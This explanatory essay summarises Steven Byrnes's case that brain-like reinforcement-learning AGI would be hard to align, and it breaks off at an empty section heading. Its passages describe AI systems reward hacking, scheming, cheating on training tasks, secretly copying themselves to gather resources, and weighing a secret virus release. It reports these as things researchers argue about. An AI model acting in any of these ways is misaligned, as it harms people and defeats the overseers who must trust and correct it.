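# Why some researchers expect brain-like reinforcement-learning AGI to be hard to align

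## What brain-like reinforcement-learning AGI means and how it would learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do, from running a company to founding a new science. *Brain-like AGI* would do this using the same kinds of learning and planning algorithms as the human brain. The case that it would be hard to control comes mainly from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who has worked on AI safety since 2021 and is now at the Astera Institute, a research organisation. He told Liron Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, that he became interested in the subject around 2019, when he heard Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who studies the brain, describe the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) as one big learning algorithm. Hawkins meant to turn that algorithm into AGI, and nobody in AI safety seemed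 to be asking what would follow if he was right.

Byrnes works on *technical alignment*, the problem of what code and training would make an AI want what its designers intend. This is separate from who builds the AI, how governments regulate it, and what its designers choose to intend. In Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (2026), an AI that only wants to design a better solar cell counts as aligned if its designers intended that.

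That post belongs to an introductory series that Byrnes first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. In his announcement of the revision, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he states the assumption that everything else depends on, which is that the brain runs some variant of *model-based reinforcement learning*, one that engineers have not yet invented.

### The parts of the learner

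In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a numerical score, and the learning algorithm adjusts the program so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. A "model-based" program also learns how its surroundings work and uses that knowledge to plan. In an "actor-critic" program, one part comes up with actions and another part rates them. For example, a warehouse robot that has to get back to its charger before its battery runs out would have four parts that matter here.

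- The *world model* is the robot's learned model of how things work. It predicts what a plan would bring about: drive through that doorway, and the charger will come into view. It improves by comparing its predictions with what the sensors report next, and it needs no reward to do so.
- The *planner*, or actor, proposes things to do, such as heading for the doorway or for the loading ramp, and runs each proposal through the world model.
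- The *value function*, or critic, is a learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will lead to. The robot carries out the plan with the highest estimate.
- The *reward function* scores what happens. Its designers write it, or train it separately, and it can be very short. Here it might be a line of code that gives 10 points when current flows into the battery.

The score then corrects the value function, and the cycle repeats. When the robot chooses between the doorway and the ramp, no reward has arrived yet, so it relies on the value function's estimate, which past rewards have shaped. Reward and value are therefore separate in this design, and they can differ.

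The standard rule for correcting the critic is the *temporal-difference update*. Write V(s) for the estimated value of the present situation s, s′ for the situation that comes next, and r for the reward received on the way. Then

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + α × error

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The critic's initial estimate is V(s). One step later, the reward received plus the discounted value of the robot's new state gives a better estimate. The error is the difference between the two, and the update moves V(s) part of the way towards the better estimate.

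Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and every estimate starts at zero. The robot goes from the corridor to the doorway (no reward) and from the doorway to the charger (10 points, and the trip ends). On the first trip, the step into the doorway gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the corridor's value stays at zero. Reaching the charger gives an error of 10 − 0 = 10, so the doorway's value rises to 5. On the second trip, the step into the doorway gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the corridor's value rises to 2.25, even though the robot has never received points there.

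| After trip | V(corridor) | V(doorway) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | close to 9 | close to 10 |

In this way, value spreads backwards from the reward to whatever reliably comes before it. If someone unplugs the charger before the fourth trip, the robot arrives and gets no reward, so the error is 0 − 8.75 = −8.75, which halves the value of the doorway. Neuroscientists have found that some dopamine neurons in animals respond much as the error term does. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* says this parallel solidified reinforcement learning as a framework for the brain.

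Real systems replace the table with a neural network, because no table could list every situation, but the logic is the same. The world model lets the system skip the trial and error. A robot that sees a locked door can predict that the route will fail and lower the plan's rating without driving there. It can also rate a route it has never taken. Because the critic rates plans by where they lead, a learner like this can easily acquire *consequentialist preferences*, meaning preferences about how the world ends up. People have these as well as preferences about how they act along the way.

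Among existing systems, Byrnes most often compares brain-like AGI to MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero learned chess, Go and a set of video games without being given the rules or any human games to copy. It built its own model of each game, searched ahead in that model, and rated the positions it reached with a learned value function. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have a safety profile closer to MuZero's than to a language model's, "although it's not exactly like either". A brain can plan much more than moves in a game, such as a career. Brain-like AGI would also learn continually, permanently changing its knowledge and values as it acted in the world. The similarity that matters for alignment is that both systems get their goals from reward. Byrnes observes in his announcement that if MuZero's reward were zero in every situation, it would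 produce random moves forever rather than take up a cause such as justice.

A learner of this design can go wrong between the designers' intention and the reward function, or between the reward function and the critic.

*Specification gaming*, also called outer misalignment or reward hacking, is earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. One program trained on Tetris learned to survive by pausing the game indefinitely. The warehouse robot would do something similar if it drew its current from another robot's battery.

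*Goal misgeneralization*, also called inner misalignment, happens when a system learns a goal that matches the reward in training but not in new situations. If every charger in the training warehouse stood under a yellow sign, the robot's critic might learn to assign value to yellow signs, and nobody would notice until the robot moved to a building where yellow signs weren't above the chargers.

Byrnes took the terms "inner" and "outer" from a 2019 paper, *Risks From Learned Optimization*, which used them for a somewhat different set-up, so readers will see both uses. A capable agent that ends up with the wrong goals through either inner or outer misalignment might start *scheming*, which means acting cooperative while secretly looking for a chance to pursue those goals.

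### How a language model comes about

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude start from a different kind of learning. In *pretraining*, a neural network processes a large quantity of human text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the fragment that came next. The penalty is about 1.6 when p is 20 percent and about 0.1 when p is 90 percent. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce this penalty. To generate text with the trained network, engineers sample a fragment according to its probabilities, add it to the text and repeat.

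This is *imitative learning*, which means training a system to output what a human would output in the same context. Byrnes thinks people underrate how odd it is. The network's learned predictions directly become its outputs. A person who listens to someone speak also gets better at predicting speech, but those predictions do not make the listener speak. Byrnes holds that people copy each other because they want to, and that this desire comes from reward.

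Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. Developers often subtract from this score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its pretrained behaviour, and some have an AI do part of the comparing. Next, *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model is rewarded for any answer that passes the check, regardless of how it reached the answer or whether people like it.

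Modern language models are therefore partly products of reinforcement learning, and some versions of RLHF use a critic during training. Byrnes's contrast is about where the competence comes from. In *Foom & Doom 2* he gives admittedly invented figures for the probability that a network produces a difficult mathematical proof. The probability is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after RLHF, and 30 percent after RLVR. Pretraining therefore multiplies the probability by about 10⁴⁷ (about 156 doublings), and all later training multiplies it by 300 (about 8 doublings). Byrnes infers that the later training mostly selects among patterns the model has already learned by imitation.

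The figures are guesses, and this way of counting favours pretraining because most of those 156 doublings are needed just to write coherent mathematics. The step from 0.1 to 30 percent matters more for explaining why one model solves a problem and another fails. Byrnes also acknowledges that his rule of thumb may stop holding if developers scale up RLVR enough. By his definition, none of a brain-like AGI's behaviour comes from imitative learning. It could read the same books, but they would only inform its world model.

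### The brain as learner and teacher

In *Two subsystems* (2026), the third post of his series, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume and consists of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is the remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem at the base of the brain.

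The large part "learns from scratch", by which he means that its outputs are useless to the animal early in life and become useful only through learning, like those of a neural network with random weights. Genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, so he does not mean a blank slate, but the content has to be learned.

The small part, the Steering Subsystem, holds what programmers call business logic, meaning specific rules for specific needs. One rule produces goosebumps when the body is cold. Another produces hunger when the body is underfed and starts rewarding the cortex for finding food. A mouse has a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, probably a bird, and directly triggers running away. The Steering Subsystem also sends out the reward signals from which the cortex learns. Byrnes attributes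 the difference between people and squirrels largely to these rewards. Both have much the same sort of learning machinery, but people are rewarded for social standing and squirrels for burying nuts.

The parts of the warehouse robot correspond fairly directly to parts of the brain. The cortex is both the world model and the planner, part of the striatum is the critic, and the innate drives of the hypothalamus and brainstem are the reward function. The brain also has a complication that the robot lacks. The Steering Subsystem has no access to learned concepts such as debt or a respected colleague, yet a person can feel sick at the thought of a debt. To explain this, Byrnes proposes a large set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, each of which uses the activity of the cortex to forecast one innate signal, such as tears, goosebumps or a sweet taste. The critic is the predictor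 that forecasts how good or bad a thought will turn out to be. Through these forecasts, a thought alone can set off an innate reaction, which can include reward.

Reward in the brain depends partly on what the animal is thinking. Byrnes calls this kind of reward function *non-behaviorist*. A *behaviorist* reward function depends only on outward behaviour and its effects. Nearly all reward functions in the research literature are behaviorist, such as those that reward winning a game or keeping a pole balanced.

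"Brain-like" refers mainly to the AGI's algorithms. Byrnes does not mean whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular brain neuron by neuron, or spiking neural networks, which mimic the electrical pulses of real neurons. He also does not assume that the AGI would have human motives. It would need the drives that general intelligence requires, probably curiosity and some attraction to human speech and activity early in training. It could do without *social instincts*, the innate drives, such as compassion and the wish to fit in, that make people care about others' feelings and approval for their own sake. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of these instincts and can still carry out elaborate plans. A programmer could also add drives that no animal has had, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. Nobody knows how human social instincts work in enough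 detail to write them as code.

### How far the neuroscience is settled

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Byrnes reports that few neuroscientists ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch, so a consensus is hard to find. He thinks Hawkins and modellers in the "connectionist" tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, probably agree with him that the cortex does. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, disagree and think that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", the view that the cortex starts life with useful behaviour already in place.

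His evidence varies in quality. For newborns, he cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph claim that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But infant studies are hard to interpret, as he admits. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue. The argument from the brain's wiring is more straightforward. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny neurons that seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection. Whatever receives this randomly mixed output therefore has to learn what it means. This argument applies only to the regions that contain such cells, though there are several.

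Byrnes puts most weight on his own experience. He has assumed learning from scratch for years and keeps finding good explanations of psychological facts. This gives him a reason to continue with the assumption, but it should persuade other people less, since he also judges which explanations are good.

Asterisk's essay offers outside support for the theory, though its author was already sympathetic, having argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. The essay cites a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory would place the innate rules that evolution produced. The finding is consistent with the theory, but a brain that also had some innate modules in the cortex might look much the same. The essay concludes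 that the theory has support from neuroscience but is "far from validated in its details".

Not all of this matters for alignment. If Pinker is right about the cortex, copying it may take longer, and Byrnes's account of where human kindness comes from may need revision. But an engineer who builds an actor-critic planner with random initial weights and writes a reward function for it has made the kind of learner described above, regardless of what turns out to be true of infants.

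### Who expects AI to take this form

When pressed for a number, Byrnes says superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but adds that it could be more or less. His main reason for looking beyond language models is that people, alone and in groups, invent things and carry out projects over years without outside help. In January 2026, his test case was founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human intervention. He judged the language models of the time to be nowhere near that, though these systems change from month to month.

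Other researchers hold similar views for different reasons. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, expect the strongest future systems to learn mainly from their own experience rather than human data. They think feedback from people can keep the rewards directed at the intended goals. Sutton does not base his view on the brain. His "bitter lesson" of 2019 was that simple general methods with plenty of computing power beat hand-crafted designs, including brain-inspired ones. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed an architecture with a world model, a planner and built-in objectives. According to Asterisk, it overlaps substantially with Byrnes's picture, although LeCun wants to rely on planning and minimize trial-and-error learning. All four think that imitating text is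 not enough to reach AGI, but they agree much less about what should replace it.

Many AI researchers don't expect AGI to work this way. According to an essay in Asterisk, they think a large enough language model may already store so much knowledge that it doesn't need to keep learning, and may predict well enough without a separate world model. The essay concedes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

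## The case that learning by reinforcement produces indifference to people

Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability from copying people, and that brain-like AGI would get none of its ability that way. His first argument for expecting trouble starts from this difference. It appears in *Foom & Doom 2* and again in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. ASI (artificial superintelligence) is AI far more capable than any person. Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its goals, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. The argument has six premises.

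1. An AI that can do something very difficult, such as running an innovative company for years, does not act at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. In practice there are two explanations. Either the AI copies what capable people do, or it searches for actions that will fulfil its desires about the future.
3. An AI that copies people picks up their ordinary decency along with their abilities.
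4. An AI that searches has only the desires that came from its reward function. Learning facts about people does not make it want to treat them well.
5. Brain-like AGI would get its competence from search.
6. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that makes people matter to an AI for their own sake.

Byrnes concludes that brain-like AGI will be indifferent to people unless someone first invents a reward function that makes it care about them. It would treat its programmers and users like any other complicated mechanism in its surroundings.

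### Search by any available means

The optimist in the dialogue objects that ruthlessness is a strangely specific trait to expect of a mind. Byrnes agrees that it is specific, since most things in the world, such as a clod of dirt, are not ruthless. But a clod of dirt can't found a company, and he thinks that once an AI can, we can infer a good deal about its character from the method that lets it do so.

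He calls the search method *consequentialism*, and brain-like AGI would use it both when it learns by trial and error and when it plans ahead. Even a plan as small as moving an arm to scratch one's nose counts, as long as past and present rewards ultimately explain why the agent wants to do it.

A search of this kind does not distinguish the means the designers intended from any others that work. Byrnes therefore calls these algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". If the designers reward an AI whenever its user is happy, the search looks for whatever is most likely to make the user happy, which may be drugging them by force. If the designers penalise the AI for lying, they can only penalise the lies they detect, so in effect it learns that getting caught is bad.

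Byrnes cites the experience of engineers who built planners and reinforcement learners before language models became dominant, and a list of exploited loopholes that DeepMind published in 2020, which includes the program that paused Tetris forever. These cases support the claim that search finds unintended ways to meet its objective, which few people dispute. But a Tetris program has no concept of a person, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a learner that understood people would treat them. Byrnes also doesn't object to using ruthless search to play chess or design chips. His worry depends on the further claim that an AI could understand people thoroughly and still not care about them.

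### Why watching people does not produce care for them

Pretraining turns an observation, such as the next letter of a text, directly into a behaviour, without any desire in between. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation". It is easiest to see in a model that has had no further training. If someone types a question about the largest island in Indonesia, the model may continue with more trivia questions, because such questions often come from quizzes.

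A language model can turn its predictions directly into output because it reads and writes the same fragments of text. A brain cannot do this with the sounds it predicts, because no simple rule converts them into commands to the muscles of the mouth and larynx.

People imitate each other selectively. Someone is more likely to try skateboarding after seeing an admired friend take it up, and less likely after seeing a despised acquaintance do so. Byrnes takes this as a sign that the desire to do something comes before imitating it. He rejects accounts of empathy that rely on "mirror neurons", cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. If he is wrong to reject them, seeing an action leads people to imitate it more directly than he allows, though an AI would work this way only if its engineers built it to.

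Byrnes illustrates the missing step with a man called Ahmed, who is standing in a queue. An observer with no social instincts learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds him being there. The observer also learns that queueing is possible and what it would lead to. None of this makes the observer want to queue, unless the observer already likes ice cream.

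The learner from the warehouse example would treat Ahmed in the same way. Seeing him updates its world model, which now predicts that queueing leads to ice cream. If the critic assigns ice cream a value of 10 and the discount is 0.9, the value of queueing rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the critic assigns ice cream a value of zero, the value of queueing stays at zero. Ahmed's enjoyment doesn't affect the value of queueing in either case, because the reward function doesn't include it.

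Knowing more about Ahmed's mind would not change the result. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets want and believe, and use that knowledge to kill them. Most people react differently to Ahmed. They notice that he looks sad and feel sorry for him, or they decide that only losers queue at that window. Byrnes thinks social instincts attach these feelings to the facts so reliably that people mistake the feelings for a natural result of understanding others.

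He cites human sociopaths as his main evidence that an intelligent mind can know a great deal about other people and still be indifferent to them. In Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which he cites, conversations about empathy mostly taught one psychopath to fake it better. These cases don't prove that every learner without social instincts will end up indifferent. A critic also assigns value to whatever reliably comes before reward, as the robot's critic did with the doorway, so an AI that got its rewards through people might come to value their approval. But the doorway lost half its value the first time the charger was unplugged, and approval could lose its value in the same way if it stopped leading to reward.

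### How much of a language model's ability is imitation

Byrnes says that imitation explains 99 percent of a language model's skilled output and later training the other 1 percent. This can be checked with his invented figures for a difficult proof. A stage of training adds log₂(chance after ÷ chance before) bits, so each bit doubles the chance.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits added | Share of all bits |
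|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| Human feedback | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

Pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits, which is 95 percent, not 99. The figures are guesses, so that difference matters less than how strongly the result depends on the first guess, the starting chance of 10⁻⁵⁰. A network with random weights gives roughly the same chance to every fragment it could write. With 50,000 possible fragments, choosing the right one takes 15.6 bits, so 156 bits is enough for only ten fragments. A real proof contains hundreds. Even if the proof could be worded in many ways, the true starting chance may be far below 10⁻⁵⁰, and pretraining's share well above 99 percent. That share would keep rising with the length of the proof, so it is weak evidence of where the mathematical skill comes from.

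Later training may strongly affect the model's character even if it is a small share of all training. If it happened to favour a rare bad habit as strongly as it favours correct proofs, it could also make that habit 300 times as common.

Byrnes's second reason for thinking that later training mostly selects among existing patterns is that it changes the weights much less than pretraining does. Training on human feedback uses far less computing power than pretraining. RLVR uses more, but he believes that most of it goes into generating attempts and that the weights are updated relatively few times. He cites one paper that measures what RLVR adds, though he is unsure how far to trust its numbers.

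In the comments on the February 2026 post, a reader asked Byrnes what would change his mind. He answered that he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, applied RLVR to random weights and got an AI that was not ruthless. He would probably be confused if RLVR went so far that a model's written reasoning no longer resembled any language and the model still behaved decently. He would perhaps be confused if models reached results that the pretrained network had almost no chance of producing (a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, for example), however cleverly anyone sampled from it.

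### From kind behaviour to treacherous behaviour

Byrnes draws three pie charts to show how training changes a language model's character. They divide its behaviour into kindness that lasts when the situation changes, kindness that turns into betrayal when an opportunity comes, and the rest, which is incoherent or bad-tempered. His charts have no numbers, so the numbers below are made up to illustrate the reasoning.

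| After | Stays kind | Turns treacherous | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 57% | 3% | 40% |
| Human feedback | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| One round of RLVR | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Three rounds of RLVR | 41% | 59% | 0% |

After pretraining, lasting kindness is far more common than treachery in a language model's behaviour, because people who act kindly in internet text don't usually turn out to be plotting something. Human feedback then removes most of the incoherent behaviour. Raters prefer kind answers, but they cannot tell lasting kindness from treacherous kindness, which looks identical until there is an opportunity for treachery. Feedback therefore increases both and leaves the ratio between them at 19 to 1. Byrnes thinks language models were at this point in about mid-2024, and that people who met a friendly chatbot then were right to take its friendliness more or less at face value.

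RLVR rewards success, however the model achieves it. The effect on the ratio is

treachery ÷ kindness (after) = treachery ÷ kindness (before) × success rate of treachery ÷ success rate of kindness

In the table, treacherous behaviour succeeds three times as often as kind behaviour. One round of selection changes the ratio of treacherous to kind behaviour from 5:95 to 15:95, and after three rounds it is 135:95. If the two succeeded equally often, the ratio would not change.

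The argument therefore depends on whether treachery really does earn more reward in training. Byrnes points to frequent users who report that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones, and to admissions by both Anthropic and OpenAI that models could pass some faulty training tasks by cheating. He expects developers to fix these faults. He describes what remains as an exchange rate between competence and treachery, and he doesn't know whether developers can gain competence without any treachery. One reason for doubt is that an AI could do almost any task better if it secretly copied itself across the internet and gathered resources, provided it could get away with this.

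The user reports are too weak to support the chart. A model that cheats on a coding test may have learned only that cheating passes coding tests, and need not be waiting for a chance to betray anyone. But the chart does show why Byrnes can trust a 2024 language model and still fear brain-like AGI. Without imitation, the AGI would lack the large share of lasting kindness from the start. He thinks language models would lose theirs if developers pushed them all the way to superintelligence.

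He admits that this is hard to believe. Most people have spent their lives among others whose kindness was usually sincere, and their experience with chatbots has been similar. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes the resulting disagreement. Critics think that people who expect alignment to be hard are too absorbed in abstract theory, and those people reply that the critics simply assume the future will be like the present.

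### Whether incentives could take the place of care

In an exchange with Byrnes, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI and economics, has argued that selfish agents mostly behave well if their institutions are good. He imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is about as capable as a person. Theft or violence could get it imprisoned or switched off, and then it would make no paperclips. If the law lets it own property and trade, its best plan is to buy or make paperclips openly.

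Barnett also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents go to war because bargaining breaks down, not just because their aims differ. Barnett thinks respect for property and contracts arose through cultural trial and error. If so, rational AIs facing the same problems might learn the same respect without human instincts.

Byrnes accepts that such an AI would cooperate whenever it benefited from doing so, but he objects to the assumption that an agent which gains by cooperating in 95 percent of situations will also cooperate in the other 5 percent. His example is an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a virus, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. The AI can't fall ill, and even if getting caught would cost it all its wealth, it can expect to end up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now. If the chance of getting caught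 rose above 50 percent, the AI would expect to lose wealth by releasing the virus. Barnett hopes good institutions could bring about this sort of change.

Byrnes thinks bargaining, as Fearon describes it, does not help much here. People would be paying the AI to leave the virus alone, which is extortion, and the AI could demand more soon afterward. An AI that could profit from a secret crime may also be unable to threaten it openly.

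His deeper objection is that human norms hold up because almost everyone, including most police officers, judges and soldiers, feels that the norms are right and will punish offenders even against their own interest. Byrnes estimates that about 1 percent of people lack this feeling. If 99 percent lacked it, enforcers would also be looking for chances to gain by breaking the rules, and groups of them could agree to change the rules.

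Barnett replies that as people lose power, AIs will find them easier to harm but will have less reason to do so, much as hunter-gatherers today rarely stand in the way of anyone's plans. He argues that AIs might protect weaker agents because they will one day be weaker than newer models themselves. He adds that AIs would produce so much wealth that even a bad bargain could leave people better off than if AI had never existed.

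Barnett disputes only the consequences of AIs' indifference to people. His argument is most convincing when AIs are roughly as capable as people and people still control the courts and the power supply, as in his paperclip example. It is much weaker once AIs are more capable than whoever is supposed to restrain them. His comparison with hunter-gatherers is also less reassuring than he intends, since many of them lost their land to people who bore them no particular ill will.

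A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argued that people read each other well, so anyone who only pretended to care about friends would fail in the long run, and that overseers can watch an AI far more closely than friends can watch each other. Byrnes answers that keeping two stories straight is easy, and that people do it whenever they discuss a television plot and then the actors. He thinks most people find lying tiring because it upsets them, which would not apply to an AI without social feelings.

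### Whether predicting people is the same as imitating them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write about AI risk, makes a different objection to the argument. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting all the text on the internet is a harder task than human intelligence can manage. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply. A network given "8,633" must find the factors to predict what comes next, which is more difficult, and for large primes no known method is fast enough.

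Yudkowsky would be surprised if the trained network thought as people do, because its training task is different from being a person, and harder. Its friendly output might then come from something quite unlike a friendly person, just as an actress can play a character she does not resemble. If that is correct, learning to imitate people does not make a model decent, and language models are more dangerous than Byrnes supposes.

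Byrnes replies that Yudkowsky is thinking of how humans predict. A person can expect something and then decide what to do about it based on what they want. A pretrained network makes no such decision because its prediction is already its output. There is therefore no hidden agent behind the output that could have its own plans.

This answers the suggestion that a predictor must have hidden motives, but it does not show that the network produces its predictions the way a human would. Yudkowsky's example doesn't show the opposite either, because it concerns what a perfect predictor would need, and real networks are far from perfect. Where a network has learned something other than the human method, the difference would show up in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes accepts that this happens, and mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its training, and the death threats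 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made under the name Sydney. He also notes that much of the training text is fiction or raw data rather than a record of how people behave. None of this helps with brain-like AGI, which would not learn by predicting and copying text.

### Whether there is a third source of competence

Readers of the February 2026 post asked how Byrnes could know that imitation and search are the only explanations. He immediately added a third, ordinary programming, in which people work out the solution and write it down, but he doesn't expect that to lead to superintelligence. He also argued that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable guess about the field today, but it is weak support for a claim about all future AI.

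Byrnes's question about where competence comes from is taken from *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, which lists more sources than Byrnes does. In one form of human feedback, people judge the AI's actions directly, so the AI relies on their ability to tell which actions are good. In another, people choose only the goal, and the system finds out for itself how to achieve it. The second form fits well into Byrnes's category of search. The first is neither pure copying nor open-ended search, but it can hardly take an AI far beyond what its judges understand.

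Commenters suggested further routes. An AI might think for a long time and then train on its best and kindest work, combine language models with conventional software, or learn from whatever surprises it, as people often do. Byrnes tests such proposals by imagining millions of AIs in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a comparable position invented language, science and industry without anyone giving them training data. He expects an AI that trains on its own conclusions to absorb its mistakes too and build on them until it produces nonsense. Software built around a language model would have to keep whole new sciences in the model's short-term memory, which he thinks cannot work. He argues that the AIs would need some way of selecting ideas that succeed to stay on course for centuries, which would again be a form of search.

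Learning from surprise improves a world model, but a system needs more than a world model to choose actions. On the other points, Byrnes is predicting what will work, and so are the commenters who disagree with him and expect self-checking and continued training in good character to keep an AI on course. Neither side has run anything like the sealed box. The disagreement matters for forecasts about AI in general, but much less for brain-like AGI, because Byrnes defines that as a system that gets its competence from reinforcement learning and planning.

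Humans are a harder case for Byrnes's argument, since his own theory says their brains run on reinforcement and search, yet most of them are not ruthless. One commenter suggested that evolution favoured people who seemed like trustworthy allies, and that the same pressure should work on AI. Byrnes replies that evolution changed the human reward function itself, whereas programmers write an AI's reward function by hand and training doesn't change it. Search makes an agent indifferent to people only if nothing in its reward concerns them, and the human reward function includes social instincts. He says only that a comparable reward function for AI "probably exists", because for all he knows, those instincts produce a kind person only with a human body, a human community and a childhood at human speed.

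## The case that no known reward function is safe

If a brain-like AGI gets its desires from its reward function, the choice of reward function matters a great deal. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes claims that nobody knows what to put in the "reward function" slot of the AGI's source code so that the AGI won't try to kill everyone. He limits this claim to the kinds of reward function that people know how to write or train today.

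### Why common sense does not fill the gaps

Language model users are accustomed to giving loose instructions, because the models have learned from human text what people mean. A request for help making paperclips, for example, gets ordinary advice. Byrnes complains that this has turned the old worry about a genie that grants wishes exactly as worded into a joke. He expects the worry to return with brain-like AGI, because a reward function is code that runs when the AI acts and returns a number, not an instruction that the AI reads.

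The warehouse robot gets 10 points when current flows into its battery, but it never sees the code that awards them. Its designers may have meant "use our chargers and leave the other robots alone", but the part they didn't write doesn't affect the points, so it doesn't affect what the robot learns to value. A cleverer robot might work out what they meant, but this would be one more fact in its world model, like the fact that Ahmed wants ice cream, and wouldn't by itself make the robot want what they wanted.

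Engineers have run into this problem for decades. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes two well-known cases. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances, earning reward indefinitely without reaching it. In 2016, Amodei and Clark of OpenAI described an agent that played the boat-racing game Coast Runners. They wanted it to finish laps quickly, but the reward came from hitting targets along the course, so the agent drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly.

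In both cases the designers rewarded progress, a practice called *reward shaping*, because an agent rewarded only at the finish may never happen to reach it. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add such rewards without changing which behaviour is best, but their method requires a correct reward function to start from.

### How experts do on a small problem

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, to write a reward function for a task small enough to check exactly. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Each participant had an hour to choose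 a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Participants could have used a correct reward function that gave 1 point when the agent was fed and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97 percent of participants added rewards or penalties for other things. The researchers then computed the best strategy under each submitted reward function and compared it with the best strategy for the real task, so poor learning could not explain a wrong result. The share of correct reward functions was 83 percent when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

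One participant gave the agent 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best strategy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking seems sensible. Most participants (83 percent) similarly reasoned about how good each situation was. Only about 30 percent of them mentioned the total reward over time, which is what a learner maximizes.

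Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function that works well with one learner may work badly with another. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did after training on them, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The correlation between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Designers who test a reward function on present-day agents would therefore learn less than they might hope about how it will work in an AGI whose algorithm nobody has invented yet.

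This was one toy task, and a professional team would have more than an hour. But the researchers gave participants the true score to check against, and AGI designers will have no such score for treating people well.

### How a small error can ruin the result

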